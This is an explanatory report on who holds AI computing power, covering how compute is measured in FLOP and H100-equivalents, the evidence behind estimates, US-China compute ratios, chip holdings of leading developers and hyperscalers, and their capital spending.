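# Who holds the computing power for AI: large American technology firms, China's national champions and the gap between them

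## How AI computing power is measured

Computing power for AI, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them for users. It comes from specialized processors called AI chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. A few large American technology companies own most of these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China, and Chinese firms such as Huawei, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek work with far fewer. The size of the gap can only be estimated, because nobody publishes a complete count and the answer depends on what one counts.

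An AI chip performs many multiplications and additions at once. Most of the work in a modern model is matrix multiplication, as Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures*. The entries of a matrix product don't depend on one another, so thousands of small circuits can compute them at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs, which developed from graphics chips, are the best-known example. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same job. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. A single AI chip at full load draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven.

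Developers use these chips for final training runs, research experiments and inference. A final training run produces the model that the developer sells. Research experiments are earlier, smaller runs that test data, designs and training methods, and many lead nowhere. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 to inference and half to research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments, so the size of a well-known training run is a poor guide to how many chips its developer has. The leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show.

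### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. That total can be approximated well from the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, or word fragments, it trains on.

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

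The 6 is the number of operations each active parameter requires per training token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass adds 4 FLOP because it contains two calculations of the same size as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, and the other finds how the error depends on the numbers each layer received, which is needed to work out the changes for the layer before. The count includes only active parameters because many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the rest require no arithmetic for that token.

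Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list of findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 80 times as much. The formula omits the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. In this simple form, it also omits the computation used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning.

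An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them would finish the example run in a week at full speed. Real clusters never reach full speed, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. The fraction of full speed a cluster achieves is called its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a figure assumed for illustration, the run would take 17 days.

### H100-equivalents and their limits

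Fleets mix chips of different makers and ages, so a plain count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, for instance, converts 147,645 units of the A100, the H100's predecessor, into 46,554 H100e, or 0.315 each.

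Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e), and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. A fleet of 100,000 B300s is therefore about 250,000 H100e, and matching it on paper would take about 329,000 910Cs (250,000 ÷ 0.76). Some forecasts use the B300-equivalent (B300e) as their unit instead, which makes a 910C about 0.3 B300e (0.76 ÷ 2.5).

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed to match 100,000 B300s |
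|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.315 | 794,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 329,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 250,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 109,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 100,000 |

The H100e reflects only a chip's peak arithmetic speed, but arithmetic speed does not limit performance on many tasks. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, which is roughly 600 operations for every byte. Generating one token for one user takes 2 operations per parameter, and an 8-bit parameter is one byte, so with a single user the arithmetic circuits would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many requests together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, but each request also needs its own memory. Training already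 processes tokens in huge batches, which is why Epoch AI considers the H100e conversion most accurate for training.

Links between chips also matter, since a large model does not fit on one chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports the index's results for the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips. The GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. Part of that gain comes from the links, since connecting the same silicon in groups of 72 instead of eight nearly doubles the capacity per chip.

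That 25 is a modelled figure for one kind of work, and it should not replace the 2.5 everywhere. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compared Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, with the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. After adjusting for price, it found that Blackwell was nearly equal to the H200 on many inference tasks, but had up to a fivefold advantage on the most favourable ones and a 1.5-fold advantage in training. The two results differ partly because Epoch AI's index measures capacity per chip, whatever the chip costs, and uses the weaker H100 as its baseline. Software also affects measured performance, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes a 2.7-fold gain in an industry benchmark from better software on unchanged hardware.

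Comparisons between chips also depend on number format. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but each halving roughly doubles the chip's speed. Not every chip supports every format, so their relative speeds change with the format used. Where a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Such a chip would count as about half an H100e if it matched the H100 at 16 bits, even though the two would be equally fast in a 16-bit training run. The B300 can also work in 4 bits, and by Nvidia's specifications it is then about three times as fast as in 8 bits, more than the usual doubling. On tasks that tolerate 4-bit precision, its lead over a chip that only goes down to 8 bits is therefore about three times what the H100e figures imply, and matching 100,000 B300s would take about 990,000 chips with the 910C's 8-bit speed.

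### Makers, owners, locations and users

A phrase like "China's compute" can refer to four different sets of chips: those Chinese firms make, those they own, those located in China and those Chinese developers use. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a case where one could defend at least five answers to the question of whose chips they are. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, presumably made them. They run in a Norwegian data center of Nscale, a British cloud company. The customer is a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

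In its ownership estimates, Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so its total for China excludes chips that ByteDance rents abroad. "China" in that data means companies based in mainland China, whether state-owned or private. The same convention gives OpenAI and Anthropic very small totals, because they rent almost all the computing power they use. It gives Google a larger total than its AI laboratory uses, because Google's chips also serve cloud customers and its own products. Epoch AI also attributes some data centers to a technology company that legally shares ownership of them with outside investors.

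Which of the four questions to ask depends on the purpose. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a matter of who makes the chips, while the chips' location determines which country's laws and power grid affect them. Who uses the chips matters most for judging what a developer could train next year, and is also the hardest of the four to observe.

### The evidence and how to read it

These estimates are based mainly on sales. Dividing a chip designer's reported revenue by an estimated average price gives the approximate number of chips sold. Estimating how many went to each buyer takes more guesswork, because buyers rarely disclose their purchases. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, splits that half using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta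 at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13%. The adjustment is a sensible judgement, but it adds nearly a fifth to Meta's estimated purchases.

Sales data also don't track chips after the first sale. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data center. In between, they may go through a distributor and a reseller. The export-control researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that smugglers can exploit every such step. Epoch AI's ownership data cover Nvidia's data center products but not its desktop chips, which Chinese companies have linked in large groups to train models,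 according to Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*.

Chips that a company designs for itself may never have a sale price. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* bases its estimate on two data centers that hold an estimated 1.3 million chips, and on a guess that these are about half of all those deployed. That implies a total of 2.6 million, but if the true share were 40%, the total would be 3.25 million.

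Customs records show where hardware crosses a border, which sales figures cannot. But their categories are broad, so OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) has to use the code for processors and controllers in general, which covered $304 billion of imports in 2023, as a stand-in for AI chips. The records also omit chips that never leave the country where they were made, so analysts have to add domestic production separately. Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ, sometimes in informative ways. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but the figures alone do not prove it.

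Researchers can track the construction and power supply of individual data centers through satellite images and building permits. These sources reveal little about who rents the machines inside, and coverage is low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

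Company statements, when they exist, are the best evidence of who uses what computing power. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a roughly 17-fold rise in H100e, more than the rise in power, because newer chips do more work per watt. No other leading developer has published such a series. Announced plans are weaker evidence than reported results. Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Nvidia chips that year, but never confirmed whether it did. Developers also often do not disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, whose training documents disclose the use of Huawei's Ascend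 chips. Press reports say that DeepSeek has also trained on Ascend chips, but its own documents do not mention it.

Since every input is uncertain, Epoch AI runs its calculations thousands of times with different plausible values and reports the median result, together with a range that contains 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for example, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100e, which supports the lower end, while nothing comparable limits the upper end. If half of all smuggling goes undetected, the true figure is about twice the documented one, but if nine-tenths does, it is ten times as large, well beyond the top of the range. An interval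 covers only the uncertainty included in the model, and a figure published without an interval is not more certain than one published with it.

The estimated ranges for two companies can overlap even when one company certainly has more chips. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million chips, of which one company bought 20% and another 15%. The first then has 1.6 to 2.4 million and the second 1.2 to 1.8 million. These ranges overlap, but both depend on the same unknown total, so the first company is ahead in every case. The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 also overlap, but either developer could have been ahead, because much of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its own chips between DeepMind and everything else.

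## How far apart the United States and China are, by country and by developer

The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as China, going by estimates from October and November 2026. Other counts give ratios as low as 5 to 1 and as high as 111 to 1. These counts differ in whether they cover the chips located in each country or the chips its companies own or make, and in whether they include everything installed so far or only a single year's additions.

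### Estimates by country

The ratio of 5 to 1 comes from a dataset of individual AI supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the recorded performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. The dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, lists 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 but covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The ratio is right only if the dataset covers the same share of American and Chinese capacity. If it covered 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 2.5 to 1, and if those shares were reversed, it would be 10 to 1. The first case seems more likely, because Chinese companies have had good reason to keep quiet about their clusters since export controls began. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of clusters planned through 2030 because they lacked information.

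Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sales data, which avoids the need to find each data center. It estimates that Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world's AI compute, based mostly on which chip models went to China. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20, and AMD the MI308X, to comply with American export rules, so nearly all of them went to Chinese buyers, as did Huawei's Ascend chips. Sales data don't distinguish an H100 smuggled into China from any other H100, and Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total.

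Counting smuggled chips would raise China's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 from 5% to about 7.5%, using Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. Those chips would be about a third of all the compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's total would then be about 2 million H100e. Its share would be about 6% with the low smuggling estimate and 11% with the high one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, a more recent figure that lies towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range. That is about 1.4 million H100e if the chips deliver as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025.

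The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That was about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies held if smuggled chips are excluded, and between nine and ten times as much if they are included. These ratios compare only ownership, since some of the hyperscalers' chips are outside the United States and foreign customers rent some of them.

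By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The figures come from its newest release, a database of chip imports published in October 2026 and updated in November, which counts chips by destination and adds those that countries make for themselves. Customs records can work for this purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so most of the world's supply has to leave through one customs border (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, on the Taiwanese site Yam News).

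China's share is about 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere ((10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.5). One possible explanation is export rules and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

The import figures come from customs forms and the ownership figures from company revenue, so the evidence is largely separate. Both are consistent with a Chinese share of roughly a tenth or a little less. Their agreement supports that figure better than either dataset could alone, although customs categories are broad and the smuggling estimate is very uncertain. Two essays from late 2026 use similar ratios. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang,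 puts it at roughly 7 to 1.

Counting what each country's companies make gives much higher ratios. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP estimates that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300e in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. The American figure counts American companies' chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. The comparison shows how little China could add if it had to rely on Huawei, but it omits every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or already own.

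Two earlier IFP scenarios for new compute in 2026 show how much those purchases matter. With no American exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China. If the US government instead allowed sales of the B30A, a slower version of the B300 intended for China, the ratio would fall below 4 to 1. IFP calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same processing speed and memory bandwidth, a difference that Chinese subsidies could cover. The ratio for all installed chips would change more slowly than the ratio for new ones, because it includes chips from earlier years.

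| Source | What it counts | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | Known supercomputers by location, May 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | Total compute, November 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, imports | Compute delivered to each country since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | Total compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, owners | Five US hyperscalers against all Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | 14 to 1 |
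| IFP | New compute in 2026 with no exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| Feith | Chips made in 2026, by maker | 43–111 to 1 |

The H100e and B300e figures behind most of these ratios measure only arithmetic speed. The gap in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their memory, would be smaller if Chinese companies use older Nvidia chips than American companies do. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but 1.4 times its memory bandwidth, while a B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth. A fleet of H200s is therefore about 1.5 times as large relative to a fleet of B300s when measured by bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed. Generating text often depends on memory bandwidth, so a ratio based on bandwidth may be a better guide for that task.

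### The gap between developers

National totals include many chips that the leading AI developers do not use. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Smaller developers and fields such as biology and robotics account for some of the rest. One country could therefore have, for example, ten times as much compute as another while its leading developer had only three times as much as the other country's leading developer.

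The best figures for individual developers are for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix of models Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier, to allow time for installation. It then divides the capacity by the power each model draws in a server, which is about 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200, plus about 14% for other equipment. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

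As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the $16.3 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. At prevailing rental prices, that comes to 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because estimating year-end capacity from annual spending requires more assumptions.

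Anthropic has published no such series. Epoch AI estimates that it had more than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because the memo came from a competitor, Epoch AI allows for a larger error. The total is plausible, since two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic held perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon's own chips, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips. The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the estimate. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, but it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

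Even with these uncertainties, OpenAI alone had almost as much compute at the end of 2025 as all of China, which had roughly 2 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than China. China's total includes smuggled chips but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI counted only hardware that physically entered the country.

No Chinese developer has disclosed its capacity in a form that allows the same calculation, so comparisons have to use spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, so the two Chinese developers together spent less than $680 million. Both are specialised AI companies without a large parent, though, and the gap is smaller for China's technology giants. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US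 and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025, between four and five times as much.

Income affects how long each side can keep paying for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10% of that of OpenAI and Anthropic together. Alibaba can also draw on profits from shopping and cloud services, but a company like Zhipu AI has to raise the money from investors.

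Parrack puts one leading American developer at about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, far below his national ratio of 9 to 1. Both ratios can be correct if the Chinese developer holds a larger share of its country's compute. For example, if it had a quarter of China's compute, the American developer would need only about a tenth of America's to have 3.5 times as much (3.5 × 0.25 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.1).

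He also argues that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. For running finished models, he uses the full national ratio, since nine times the chips can serve about nine times as many AI workers. In his example, China uses half its compute for research and the United States matches that amount, which leaves the United States with about 17 times as much as China for everything else (8.5 ÷ 0.5). That figure assumes the United States matches China's research compute only once. If four American developers each matched it separately, the United States would have 7 of its 9 units left to China's 0.5, a ratio of 14 to 1.

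If the Chinese government had put every chip in the country into one project at the end of 2025, that project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI. The government would have had to take chips away from every Chinese company already using them to serve customers.

### The largest training runs

Training runs are easier to compare than chip fleets when developers publish details of the runs. Epoch AI's model database, shown in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, gives the total FLOP for each model, including the main training and later fine-tuning. Epoch AI uses the developer's total if one is reported and otherwise estimates it, for example from the number of chips and how long they ran. It doesn't adjust for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

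The largest known American training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that figure is inferred because xAI has not published a total. Readers can calculate the totals for several Chinese models from disclosed figures. Alibaba has disclosed that its 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, all of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's 2025 open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, trained on twice as many tokens but has only 22 billion active parameters, so it took less compute, about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

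Alibaba has said that the larger Qwen3-Max has over a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many of the parameters are active, so its training compute can only be estimated. Training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 50 billion active parameters, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ with 100 billion.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
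| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI, United States | 5 × 10²⁶ | Inferred by Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | Alibaba, China | 1.1–2.2 × 10²⁵ | Tokens disclosed, active parameters assumed |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | Alibaba, China | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | Alibaba, China | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Calculated from disclosed figures |

Grok 4 therefore took between 20 and 100 times as much training compute as these Chinese models. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the Grok 4 total includes reinforcement learning and the simple formula leaves it out. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the ratio may differ for 2026 models.

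The gap between training runs is wider than the gap between countries, so a shortage of chips in China as a whole can't fully explain it. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 8% of the compute in China at the end of 2025, but one developer would have to hold all those chips, link them and spare them from serving customers for three months. xAI could do this at a single site. Its Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, at a hardware cost of $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

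### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes figures for computing power in exaflops, here meaning 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 35% of it for AI, which they call "intelligent" computing.

It is tempting to divide 300 exaflops by the speed of an H100. The answer depends on the number format:

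| H100 speed used | H100s needed for 300 exaflops |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second | 150,000 |
| 16-bit, about 10¹⁵ a second | 300,000 |
| Ordinary 32-bit, about 6.7 × 10¹³ a second | 4.5 million |

The results differ thirtyfold, and the highest is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips in China. Knowing the format would not be enough to convert the total into AI chips, because it also includes ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. An office server's processor adds to the exaflops but is nearly useless for training a large model. The 35% for AI comes to 105 exaflops, which could still mean anything from about 50,000 to 1.6 million H100s. A list of chips by model and quantity would make a conversion possible, but the published totals do not include one.

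### Whether the gap is widening

The world's AI computing capacity is growing so fast that China has to expand its own capacity several-fold every year to keep its share. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that slower rate, growth in the total will gradually slow to match it.

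American companies' computing power has grown faster than the world total. The five hyperscalers' share of all AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, and Anthropic's about fivefold or more. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. The average per company is about nine times what Alibaba plans to invest per year.

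The import data show the same trend. The United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that half-year accounted for roughly a third of everything delivered since 2022, and the American share before 2026 was about 69%. 何 describes this as a widening lead over China, which is probably right, but the American gain could have come partly from other countries' shares. If China's share stayed at 10%, the ratio of American to Chinese new compute rose from about 7 to 1 before 2026 to 8 to 1 in the first half of 2026.

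The cluster dataset's ratio of 5 to 1 for May 2025 and the later ratio of 7 to 1 come from different methods, so the rapid widening they appear to show is not reliable evidence of a trend.

How the gap changes depends heavily on imports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of computing power in China, at least in rated speed. This happened because Nvidia's official exports were paused. Huawei's output is growing more slowly than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects it to fall from less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory. With domestic chips alone, China would fall further behind every year. Legal purchases of Nvidia's H200, smuggling and rented capacity abroad all help China keep up, and American policy affects each of them.

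The gap in compute can also be expressed as a delay. If American compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a country with a seventh as much has what the United States had about 20 months earlier. At 2.5-fold growth, the delay is about 25 months. Freedom Frequency puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at six to nine months, so Chinese developers are much closer in model quality than in compute.

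## Five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips

The five hyperscalers account for most of the American lead, and held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held about a quarter. Google's share was about five times that of all Chinese companies combined, not counting smuggled chips.

### What each company holds

Epoch AI estimates that Google has 4.98 million H100e and Meta has 2.31 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle without uncertainty ranges. The table's ranges for those three use the same proportional error as Meta's, from 19% below the estimate to 23% above it. Oracle's real range is probably wider, because few analysts have estimated its purchases.

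| Company | H100e at end of 2025 (millions) | 90% interval | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | Google TPU, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 2.8–4.3 (assumed) | Nvidia |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 2.0–3.1 (assumed) | Nvidia, Amazon Trainium |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 (assumed) | Nvidia |

The five estimates add up to 14.3 million H100e, out of about 20 million sold worldwide. Google is very probably first, since the top of Microsoft's assumed range barely reaches the bottom of Google's. Amazon and Meta could be in either order.

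These totals include all chips sold, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of Google's, or 3.4 million H100e, were running at the end of 2025. The share was that low because Google's holdings grew 3.7-fold during the year, so many of the chips had only just arrived.

Ending the list at five companies is partly a convention. CoreWeave, a cloud company that does little besides rent out Nvidia chips, owned about 852,000 H100e according to Epoch AI, not far behind Oracle. xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, had about 554,000 in its two main data centers. The rest belongs to Chinese companies, dozens of smaller cloud companies and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's name for data centers that governments outside the United States promote. Those projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025.

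### Google's own chips

Google owes its lead to the TPU. Its TPUs came to about 3.73 million H100e at the end of 2025 (interval 3.07 to 4.55 million), three-quarters of its AI computing power. With only its Nvidia chips, about 1.23 million H100e, it would be roughly level with Oracle. The TPU fleet's computing power quadrupled during 2025. Google received about 2 million TPUs in both 2024 and 2025, so the growth came from faster chips. The average TPU delivered in 2025 was at least three times as fast as the average one delivered in 2024.

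The main advantage of designing chips is lower cost. Google develops the TPU with Broadcom, a chip company that also supplies the finished chips, and avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, or about $4,500 for each H100e it added. In 2024 Google ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s for about $15 billion, or $15,000 per H100e. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the payments to Broadcom cover only the chips and Nvidia's price probably includes other parts of the server.

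A fairer comparison includes the cost of servers, buildings and electricity. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that an hour on a TPUv7 then costs 44% less than an hour on a GB200, which has similar arithmetic speed. A developer that rents Nvidia chips also pays the cloud company's profit. Epoch AI concludes that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, probably gets its computing power for less than $1 per H100e-hour, under half the cloud price of Nvidia chips. At that rate, a million H100e cost less than $8.7 billion a year.

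The TPU does less to solve the supply problem. Google doesn't have to wait behind Nvidia's other customers, but it needs the same factories in Taiwan as Nvidia and the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor. One industry analyst says Google buys large numbers of Nvidia chips because it has too few TPUs to fill its data centers. Many of its cloud customers also prefer Nvidia.

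The TPU has affected prices even for companies that don't use it. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that OpenAI saved about 30% on its computing fleet before it had installed any TPUs, because its suppliers feared losing business to Google. SemiAnalysis also reports that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, so the chips are good enough for the most demanding work.

The other large owners are trying to copy Google. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 in January 2026, and Meta plans mass deployment of its MTIA 500 for late 2027. Epoch AI leaves Meta's and Microsoft's own designs out of its totals because the two companies produce far fewer of them than Google and Amazon do of theirs. Low volume is a disadvantage because a chip's design costs the same whether a company builds ten thousand or two million. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers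 Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* is therefore too generous about chips when it says that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had each closed the gap in chips, power and models by mid-2026.

### How profits become chips

The money for the building boom came first from older businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as 정 reported in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (2026). Search, advertising and related services brought in $96.3 billion of its $127.6 billion revenue. Meta's money came from advertising, Amazon's from its shops and cloud services, and Microsoft's from software. No company that sold only AI models had comparable profits when the boom began.

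These companies put the profits into capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings. By late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had raised their combined forecast for 2026 from $650 billion in April to $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
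|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

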